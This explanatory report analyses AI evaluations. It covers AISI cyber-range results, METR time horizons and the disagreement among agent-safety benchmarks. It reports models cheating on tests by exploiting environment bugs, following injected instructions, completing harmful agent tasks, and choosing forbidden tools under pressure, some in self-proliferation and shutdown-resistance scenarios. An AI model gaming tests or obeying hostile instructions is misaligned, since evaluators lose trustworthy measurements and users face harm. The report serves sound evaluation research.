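A time horizon summarises results and is not a separate kind of task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. Evaluators measure or estimate how long each task takes human experts, then calculate how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. AISI calculates its cyber horizon from its own short tasks, so a model that does well on those tasks will have a long cyber horizon almost by definition. Agreement between the short tasks and the simulated networks is better evidence that both measure the same ability.

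### The same leader, but different gaps

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, has results of both kinds. Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. On short tasks, however, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had success rates broadly similar to Mythos Preview's at several levels of difficulty, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*.

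The gap was wider on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished any. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. One likely reason is that scores on the easier short tasks can't rise much further, since Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of those at the second-lowest level. The network also requires a model to link dozens of steps across many machines, a skill that isolated challenges barely test.

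In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and for a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. The later checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. On the six short tasks that take experts eight hours or more, Mythos Preview succeeded every time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did so on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

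Mythos Preview is therefore ahead on both measures, but neither lead is firm. On the short tasks, it leads by one task, and only under a tight budget. On the network, 3 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with a rate from 26% to 88%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.37 for the difference. GPT-5.5 also did exactly as well as the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview, so the observed order depends on which checkpoint AISI tested.

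With ten attempts per model, an evaluator can detect only very large differences in completion rates. If one model never finishes, another must finish at least five of its ten attempts for the difference to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true completion rates of 30% and 60% (80% power), an evaluator would need about 42 attempts per model.

Counting steps gets more information from each attempt, but the steps must be done in order, so a model stuck at step 11 never reaches step 20, even if it could do that step. On AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, the April checkpoint got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial ones. The later checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts. More attempts at one network also can't show whether a model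 would do equally well on a different one.

### Open-weight models lose ground on the network

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with closed models already on the market and matched each open model with the closed models that performed most like it.

| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Result on The Last Ones |
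|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

GLM-5.2 outperforms DeepSeek V4-Pro on both short tasks and the simulated network, but both models compare less well with closed models on the network than on short tasks. Judged on short tasks alone, GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.6, but on the network it kept pace only up to step 11 and then stalled.

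AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has only a few networks but many short tasks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep following a long plan. Refusals seem to have little effect on the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a short task, but a few repeat attempts got a result.

Giving every model the same number of tokens is also a choice, and comparing models at equal cost could narrow the gaps between them. A full attempt cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds.

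Overall, AISI estimates that the open models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from this result, so the lag may differ for biology or persuasion. Caution is warranted even among technical skills. METR (2026) found that time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.

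### A harder network that every Astra run solved

AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

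A split this clean leaves little doubt that both Astra models are better at this task than Sol. Both Astra models have a perfect score, so we compare them on time and cost instead. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

The result is a less clear measure of danger. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, so it measured their ability rather than what an ordinary customer could do with them. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration error let the models start closer to the internal systems than AISI intended. These conditions could raise success rates without changing how the models rank, provided that all three models faced them.

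Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the network. A network that takes five months to build may therefore go from too hard for every model to too easy for the best ones within one model generation.

### 50% and 80% horizons

Time horizons are meant to avoid this problem by placing easy and hard tasks on one scale. If t is the time a human expert needs for a task, METR models the chance that an AI model succeeds as

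p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of just under 12 hours in METR's March 2026 estimates. Its slope was about 0.6, which makes its 80% horizon about 70 minutes. Both figures describe the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. They don't measure how long the model can work unattended, and an AI model that succeeds at a task is usually several times faster than a person.

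Models can rank differently on the two horizons. Suppose another model had a 50% horizon of 6 hours but a steeper slope of 1.2. Its 80% horizon would be 1.9 hours, so it would have a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.6 but a longer 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is more relevant to an attacker who can easily try again, and the 80% horizon is more relevant to a long operation that can't be repeated.

But some of these reversals may be noise. In a March analysis of its own method, METR (2026) found that one slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each model. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both horizons must rank the models in the same order.

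AISI reports 80% horizons for its cyber tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes under AISI's budget of 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's software results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The two bodies agree closely on the pace of progress, but they could still rank models of the same age differently.

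### Too few long tasks

A time horizon is most reliable when a model solves the shorter tasks and fails the longer ones, because the data then show where its success rate drops. The best models now solve many of the longest tasks too. In January, METR (2026) reported that its suite has 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. None takes more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

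AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and its longest takes 12 hours. It keeps the token budget low partly because, without this limit, models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The limit may also affect the gaps between models, because recent ones gain disproportionately from larger budgets.

Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of results can change a model's estimate substantially. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. When METR excluded the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, about 15% of the suite, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' estimates changed by only 5 to 10%, so Opus 4.6's estimate would be roughly a fifth higher than GPT-5.2's instead of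 double. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them, and Anthropic said it had not trained on them.

Easy tasks can distort the result as well. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so the curve reached 50% at a longer task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

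The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are therefore likely to include many overestimates, which probably inflates the horizons of the strongest models.

These problems affect the estimated length of each model's time horizon more than the ranking of models. The models attempt largely the same tasks, so a misjudged task length shifts all their horizons in the same direction. METR notes that comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more certain than the separate intervals suggest, but it sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

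### How the treatment of cheating moves GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and could not settle on a time horizon because the model cheated often. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold.

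METR normally counts such runs as failures. It also calculated the results with them discarded and with them counted as successes. The last column compares the results with the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Cheating runs count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Sol compared with Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About level |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Six times as long |
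| Successes | Over 270 hours | – | More than 22 times as long |

Under the usual rule, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* places Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos Preview. If METR discards the cheating runs, Sol moves well past Opus 4.6, but it is unclear whether it also passes Mythos Preview because the tasks are too short to measure either model properly. If cheating counts as success, Sol appears to be far beyond the other models. Opus 4.6 came out four months before Sol, and the usual trend would predict about one doubling in that time, while the 270-hour time horizon would require more than four.

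Persuasion testers face a similar choice with refusals. Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which may be untrue. Discarding such runs avoids that assumption, but for Sol it left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating runs as successes measures whether the model can pass by any means, which would be a poor measure of software engineering.

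METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Evaluators may therefore be able to agree that a model is below a threshold even when they can't rank it.

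Cheating rates depend on the test as well as the model. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task can change them. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI also found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cyber tasks. A ranking of such models is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says how many runs involved cheating and how those runs were scored.

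### Tasks that a program can't mark

Longer tasks would extend the scale, but most of the tasks described so far are also limited to answers that a program can check. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially but that models remained weaker on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

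Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Using data from inside OpenAI, he argues that the 80% horizon on the company's real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This was not a controlled test, since staff choose which tasks to give a model and may choose harder ones as models improve. But his argument fits METR's finding that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. A horizon measured on tidy, automatically scored tasks is therefore weak evidence of how long a model could pursue a messy real operation, even if it ranks the models correctly.

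## Agent-safety benchmarks that rank the same models differently

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by sending email or running code. Agent-safety benchmarks test whether an agent carries out harmful requests, obeys hostile instructions hidden in material it reads, and recognises unsafe behaviour. They measure an agent's willingness to cause harm and its robustness to attack more than its capability.

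Agent-safety benchmarks still matter for interpreting dangerous-capability scores. A separate measure of willingness would help evaluators tell whether a low score on a cyber or persuasion task reflects refusal or inability. A capable model that a stranger can hijack through an email is also dangerous, even when its user means no harm. If one safety score could stand in for the others, evaluators could report it beside each capability score. Two recent comparisons, using five benchmarks between them, tested whether one can.

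| Benchmark | What the model faces | What counts against it | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | A user asks for a harmful task that takes several tool calls | Completing the task | Rubrics and an LLM judge |
| AgentDojo | An ordinary task, with a hostile instruction hidden in the data | Carrying out the hidden instruction | Automatic check of the environment |
| InjecAgent | A tool returns text with a hostile instruction in it | Calling the attacker's tool | Fixed rule |
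| ODCV-Bench | A work target that is easier to hit by breaking an ethical or legal constraint | Breaking the constraint | Four LLM judges |
| R-Judge | Stored records of what other agents did | Labelling safe records unsafe, or the reverse | Comparison with known labels |

AgentDojo and InjecAgent both measure resistance to hidden instructions, called prompt injections, so they should agree with each other. There is less reason to expect agreement among the other benchmarks.

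### Twelve models on four benchmarks

In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) catalogued 40 benchmarks and compared twelve models on four of them. They ran 50 cases per model on AgentHarm, 50 on InjecAgent, and 50 in each of up to five AgentDojo "workspaces", such as banking and travel. For ODCV-Bench, they used its released results on 40 scenarios, each in two versions. In the table, higher scores indicate less safe models.

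| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
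| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | – | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The rankings seem to contradict one another. Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 is the safest on ODCV-Bench and ties for the least safe on AgentDojo. For the eleven models with complete results, Li and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.10 (p = 0.94), on a scale where 0 means no agreement among the rankings and 1 means complete agreement.

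Four unrelated tests would give a W of about 0.25, so 0.10 is below chance. It corresponds to a mean pairwise ρ of (4 × 0.10 − 1)/3 = −0.20. The p-value means that about 94% of random orderings would agree at least this well.

Li and colleagues consider the result consistent with four independent dimensions of safety. But with only eleven models, the mean ρ would have to reach about 0.28 for W to be statistically significant, so weak agreement among the rankings could easily go undetected.

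### Ties and the influence of Grok 4.20

The figure of −0.20 is also less exact than it looks, because the formula assumes no ties and ten of the eleven models score zero on InjecAgent. The other, Grok 4.20, scores 0.02, which is one successful attack in 50 and could easily be chance. Li and colleagues had already switched to the benchmark's stronger attacks because the standard ones produced near-zero scores for most models. A score of zero in 50 cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to 7%, so the ten models may differ in ways the test can't detect.

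AgentHarm separates most of the models only slightly better. All of them except Grok score between 0.04 and 0.20, with heavily overlapping intervals. GPT-5.4, which ties for the best score, also judged this benchmark.

W is 0.15 when recalculated from the published scores with tied models sharing the average rank, or 0.19 with a correction for ties. The next table shows the underlying correlations.

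| Pair | ρ, eleven models | ρ without Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm and InjecAgent | 0.51 | – |
| AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench | 0.50 | – |
| AgentDojo and AgentHarm | −0.32 | −0.08 |
| AgentDojo and InjecAgent | −0.51 | – |
| AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench | −0.63 | −0.50 |
| Mean | −0.02 | −0.17 |

The mean correlation of −0.02 suggests no agreement rather than opposite rankings. Every correlation with InjecAgent depends entirely on Grok, because InjecAgent can't rank the remaining models.

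### A possible reversal of the AgentDojo scores

All three correlations involving AgentDojo are negative, and the other three are positive. This could reflect a real trade-off, or AgentDojo's scores may run in the opposite direction from the other benchmarks' scores.

Li and colleagues calculated the rate of successful attacks as one minus AgentDojo's "security" output, which is correct if that output is the share of attacks the model resisted. But Invariant Labs, which helped develop AgentDojo, describes security as "whether an attacker can achieve their goal". If the software records a 1 when the attacker succeeds, the calculation gives the share of attacks that failed. The description doesn't show how the software codes the result, so a reversal is possible but not established.

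The scores give some reason to suspect that the AgentDojo column is reversed. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all score 1.00 on AgentDojo, which would mean that every attack succeeded, yet the same three models resisted all 50 attacks on InjecAgent. If the column is reversed, they resisted every attack on both benchmarks.

Li and colleagues argue instead that these models are highly capable and follow all instructions, including injected ones. This is possible, since a weak model may fail to carry out an attack that a strong one completes. They also point out that the model rankings are similar across four of the AgentDojo workspaces (τ_b between 0.76 and 0.92). But this similarity doesn't show whether the rankings are reversed, because a reversal would flip the rankings in all the workspaces and leave the correlations between them unchanged.

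A smaller problem with the fifth workspace is that Li and colleagues' average may count some tasks twice for five models, and it doesn't cover the same tasks for every model. They averaged over both "workspace" and "workspace_plus", although only those five models completed the larger set. According to the documentation for Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a version of the benchmark in a public library of evaluation code, "workspace_plus" already includes the "workspace" tasks.

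Reading a few transcripts would show whether a higher score means a safer or a less safe model. Li and colleagues released summaries but not the full logs, so an outsider would probably have to rerun some cases. Developers' own injection tests could serve as a rougher check if they used comparable attacks.

The conclusion depends heavily on the direction of the AgentDojo column. With that column reversed, all six correlations are positive and their mean is 0.46. W, corrected for ties, rises to 0.56, which would be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01). Most of that agreement would still come from Grok, which would be the least safe of the eleven models on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, the mean correlation falls to 0.21 and is no longer significant. The study is therefore weak evidence that the four benchmarks measure unrelated things, but it gives no reason to treat them as interchangeable.

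### Eighteen models on three benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025 for *Safety, or Just Capability?*, a larger comparison that doesn't depend on AgentDojo. Eighteen of the models have usable scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Only five completed AgentDojo, too few to show whether it agrees with InjecAgent, the other injection benchmark.

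On all three measures, a higher score means safer behaviour. R-Judge specificity is the share of safe records that the model labels as safe. InjecAgent robustness is the share of the model's valid outputs in which the injection fails. AgentHarm safety is one minus the average share of each harmful task's criteria that the model met. The table shows four of the eighteen models, with their ranks in brackets.

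| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (17th, tied) |

R-Judge and AgentHarm scores correlate at 0.02 across the eighteen models. The other pairs have slightly more models in common, and correlate at 0.30 for R-Judge and InjecAgent and −0.33 for InjecAgent and AgentHarm. A shortage of test items can't explain the disagreement, because all three scores have a reliability of at least 0.96. Scores also vary much more across these models than across Li and colleagues' newer ones. InjecAgent robustness, for example, ranges from 0.31 to 0.94.

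Llama-3.1-8B probably ranks first on AgentHarm partly because it lacks the ability to complete the tasks. The score measures how much of a harmful task a model completes and doesn't count refusals separately, so a model can rank as safe either by refusing or by trying and failing. This small model is among the weakest of the eighteen on science questions, and only 116 of its 300 InjecAgent outputs were valid, which suggests that it struggles with tools.

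The problem is probably common, since Li and colleagues found that 24 of their 40 benchmarks measure only unsafe behaviour and don't check whether the model can complete ordinary tasks. This matters when safety scores accompany capability scores. An evaluator who mistakes a failed attempt for unwillingness may miss that a better scaffold could make the model more dangerous even if its willingness stayed the same.

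Invalid outputs cause a similar problem on InjecAgent. Llama-3.1-8B's robustness is 32% when Wang and colleagues exclude its invalid outputs, 12% when they count them as successful attacks, and 74% when they count them as safe. Counting them as safe moves the model from 17th place to 13th. More capable models tend to produce valid outputs more often (ρ = 0.55), so excluding invalid ones doesn't affect all models equally.

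### Always answering "unsafe" beats five real models

R-Judge's official score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision P is the share of the records labelled unsafe that really are unsafe. Recall R is the share of unsafe records that the model labels as such. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a program answers "unsafe" every time without looking at the record. It catches every unsafe record, so R = 1. Its precision equals the share of unsafe records in the whole test, π, so

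F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

Of the 571 records in R-Judge, 301 are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results score lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though all five distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

The formula gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record, although wrongly labelling one unsafe lowers precision. The baseline also depends on the share of records that are unsafe. If that share were 90%, the same program would score 0.95.

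F1 rates o3-mini and Llama-3.1-8B about equally, but balanced accuracy puts o3-mini well ahead. o3-mini, which has the highest specificity of the models tested, correctly identifies 97% of safe records but only about 55% of unsafe ones, and its F1 is 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B labels nearly every record unsafe, and its F1, calculated from its published figures, is also roughly 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of safe and unsafe records that a model gets right, is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B. Giving the same answer for every record would score 0.50.

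Specificity has the opposite weakness, since a program that always answers "safe" would get a perfect score. Across 20 models, F1 on R-Judge has a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, and balanced accuracy has one of 0.71, but specificity has one of only 0.16. Two evaluators could therefore use the same answers and disagree about whether R-Judge mainly tracks general capability. Reporting both the false-positive and false-negative rates would avoid this problem.

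### Correlations that changed as models were added

Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64. This suggested a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks also mistake harmless behaviour for danger. When they expanded the set to eighteen models, the correlation was 0.02.

Chance could explain the early result. With seven models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative, about one time in seven. When the team drew random sets of seven from the eighteen models, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation across all eighteen models is also imprecise, because it ranges from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer's models are left out.

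Several other correlations in the study changed as the number of models grew.

| Correlation | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety | −0.64 (7 models) | 0.02 (18) |
| R-Judge specificity and MMLU | 0.85 (9) | 0.16 (20) |
| R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaks, adjusted for capability | 0.41 (18) | 0.23 (25) |
| Capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
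| Capability and resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21) | 0.34 (41) |

Capability here is an average of MMLU and GPQA scores. The blackmail and leaking test places a model in fictional scenarios where it could do either. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

After more models were added, four of the five correlations moved towards zero and the fifth moved away from it. Striking early results usually weaken in follow-up work, because a correlation that stands out in a small sample often does so partly by luck. For both correlations with capability, the interval around the change includes zero. The newer models may also behave differently from the older ones.

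Differences between developers may be another reason the choice of models matters. Among models with similar capability scores, o3-mini scores 0.99 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, Grok-4.3 scores 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scores 0.19.

### Two tests of harmful compliance agree

One result looks like real convergent validity. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test that uses StrongREJECT, a set of forbidden requests. They put 50 of the requests into each of three published jailbreak templates and had GPT-4o judge the replies. After adjusting for capability, they found a correlation of 0.72 between safety on the two tests across 19 models (p = 0.0005).

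AgentHarm and the jailbreak test measure the same construct, AgentHarm through tasks carried out with tools and the jailbreak test through written answers. The other benchmarks provide the contrast that Campbell and Fiske's scheme requires. After the same adjustment, the jailbreak test correlates at only −0.11 with R-Judge specificity and 0.21 with InjecAgent robustness. A model's willingness to do harm when a user asks thus seems to carry over from conversation to tool use, but its resistance to hidden instructions may be a separate trait.

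Some of the agreement could have come from weak models failing at both tests. To check, the team replaced AgentHarm's score with the rate at which models refused its tasks. The correlation was still 0.67, so models' willingness to do harmful tasks probably accounts for most of the agreement. High AgentHarm safety also doesn't seem to come from refusing anything that looks suspicious, since it had almost no correlation (0.01) with how readily 17 of the models answered harmless questions that sound dangerous.

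The strength of the correlation is uncertain. Resampling whole developers gives an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result, and the correlation could lie between 0.46 and 0.78 depending on what they would have scored. In the least favourable case, the interval would include zero. OpenAI models also served as judges on both tests, so a shared bias could have raised the correlation, although a different judge ranked the models almost identically on the jailbreak test (ρ = 0.98).

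The jailbreak test first used a single template, which eleven of 22 models resisted completely. With so many perfect scores, its correlation with AgentHarm was only 0.50. Adding two more templates separated the models and raised the correlation to 0.72. A test whose attacks are too easy to resist may therefore understate agreement between benchmarks, which is one reason not to conclude much from the many zeros on InjecAgent in the twelve-model study.

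Wang and colleagues also tested whether any of the three safety scores predicts success on ordinary multi-turn retail tasks. Capability predicted success (ρ = 0.60), but none of the safety scores detectably improved the prediction. With 19 or 20 models, the researchers could reliably detect only adjusted correlations of about 0.6 or more, so weaker links may exist.

### The correlation to expect from noise alone

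Noise limits how strongly two tests can correlate, and the limit can be low when each model gets only a few runs. Suppose one model fails 20% of the time and another 40%, and each gets six runs. The safer model will score better about 68% of the time, tie 19% of the time, and score worse 13% of the time.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, show how to calculate the correlation to expect, given such noise, between two tests that have the same true ranking of models. They built five simulated office workflows in which several agents work together, and tested ten models on each. In each workflow, something can go wrong even when every step looks reasonable.

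| What goes wrong | Runs per model | Failure rates across models |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' separate payments to a customer together exceed a shared cap | 6 | 33–100% |
| A reviewer accepts a powerful manager's false explanation of an incident | 12 | 0–67% |
| A customer receives a false statement about whether a discount has approval | 15 | 7–60% |
| Restricted information reaches someone without permission | 9 | 11–100% |
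| A contract goes to a reviewer who lacks the relevant policy | 24 | 17–92% |

The ten pairs of risks have a mean ρ of 0.36. GPT-5.6 Terra, for instance, has the lowest or joint lowest failure rate on three of the five risks but disclosed restricted information in two-thirds of its runs. To find out whether noise could have hidden a single common order, Ma and colleagues did the following for each pair:

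1. They took the models' observed failure rates on the first risk as the true order.
2. They kept the set of observed rates on the second risk but reassigned them among the models, so that both risks ranked the models as similarly as possible.
3. They treated these rates as the true ones and drew a new number of failures for each model at random, using the real number of runs.
4. They calculated ρ between the two sets of simulated results, and repeated the draw 20,000 times.

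The simulated correlations show what to expect if the models have the same order on both risks and the measured orders differ only because the number of runs is limited. The median simulated correlation averages about 0.73 across the ten pairs, twice the observed mean. All ten observed correlations are below the simulated median for their pair, and six are below the range that contains 95% of the simulated values.

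The strength of the evidence for disagreement varies by pair. Disclosure and misrouting correlate at 0.34, well below the simulated range of 0.55 to 0.94, so noise is a poor explanation for their disagreement. Payments and false discount statements have almost the same correlation, 0.35, but their simulated range is 0.02 to 0.86, so those two risks could rank the models in the same order.

If the five rankings were unrelated, their mean ρ would usually fall within about 0.22 of zero, given about nine models per pair. The observed mean is 0.36, and all ten correlations are positive. The models therefore seem to have some common order of safety across these workflows, but the rankings agree less than they would if the order were identical and only noise made them differ.

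This method serves the same purpose as Spearman's correction for unreliability. It needs only each model's rate and number of runs, and it reproduces the ties that are common when models have six or nine runs each. However, the simulation treats the observed rates as true, although noise has probably spread them further apart than the true rates are. Models that differ more are easier to rank, so the simulated correlations are likely to be somewhat too high, which would make the case against a common order somewhat weaker than it appears.

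The simulation also leaves out variation between cases. The false-explanation workflow uses one incident, the discount workflow one transcript and the misrouting workflow one contract. A model that handles one contract badly might do well with another, and more runs on the same contract wouldn't reveal this. Some of the differences in ranking between risks may therefore come from the particular cases used. To find out, evaluators would need to test several cases for each risk and check whether model rankings are more similar between cases of the same risk than between cases of different risks.

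## How pressure, attack route and test software change a ranking

The benchmarks that Li and colleagues compared differ in task, attacker and scorer, so we can't tell which difference causes them to disagree. Other researchers have kept the models and tasks largely the same and changed one condition. This can change the models' scores, their ranking, or both. If pressure raises every model's rate of harmful actions by 30 points, all the models look worse but the ranking stays the same. If it raises one model's rate by 70 points and another's by 5, a ranking from a test without pressure may be wrong for models under pressure.

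### Rising pressure on twelve models

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models resort to a dangerous tool when a safe one keeps failing. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself, gathering resources or resisting shutdown). Each is run under each of six kinds of pressure, for a total of 5,874 test cases.

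In each case, the model has a job, a task, a safe tool and a forbidden tool. The model is told that either tool would complete the task and that using the forbidden one would have serious consequences. Because the tools are simulated, the model needs no skill in hacking or biology to use them, so the score measures its propensity to choose the forbidden tool rather than its ability to cause harm.

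A run proceeds as follows:

1. The model receives the task without any pressure and has up to 12 turns. The safe tool always returns an error, and the model learns that the fault lies in the system and not in its request.
2. If the model gives up or runs out of turns without using the forbidden tool, it receives a message that presses it to finish, and it gets up to 12 more turns.
3. Up to twelve such messages follow one another, each more intense than the last. A distant deadline may shrink to less than an hour, for instance, and the senders range from an automated system to senior executives.
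4. The run ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or the last message has had no effect.

Besides deadlines, the kinds of pressure are financial losses, threats to the model's own operation, offers of power, shrinking resources and weaker oversight.

The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model had used the forbidden tool by a given point. The figures for one and four messages are estimates, calculated from each model's final score and the published share of its failures that had occurred by then. In the last column, the forbidden tool has a harmless-sounding name but the same warning about its consequences.

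| Model | No pressure | After 1 message | After 4 | After 12 | After 12, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 6 | 9 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 7 | 11 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 9 | 12 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 11 | 14 | 22.9 | 48.5 |
| o3-mini | 15.6 | 18 | 25 | 33.2 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 14 | 22 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 28 | 46 | 55.4 | 61.9 |
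| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 50 | 61 | 66.5 | 83.7 |
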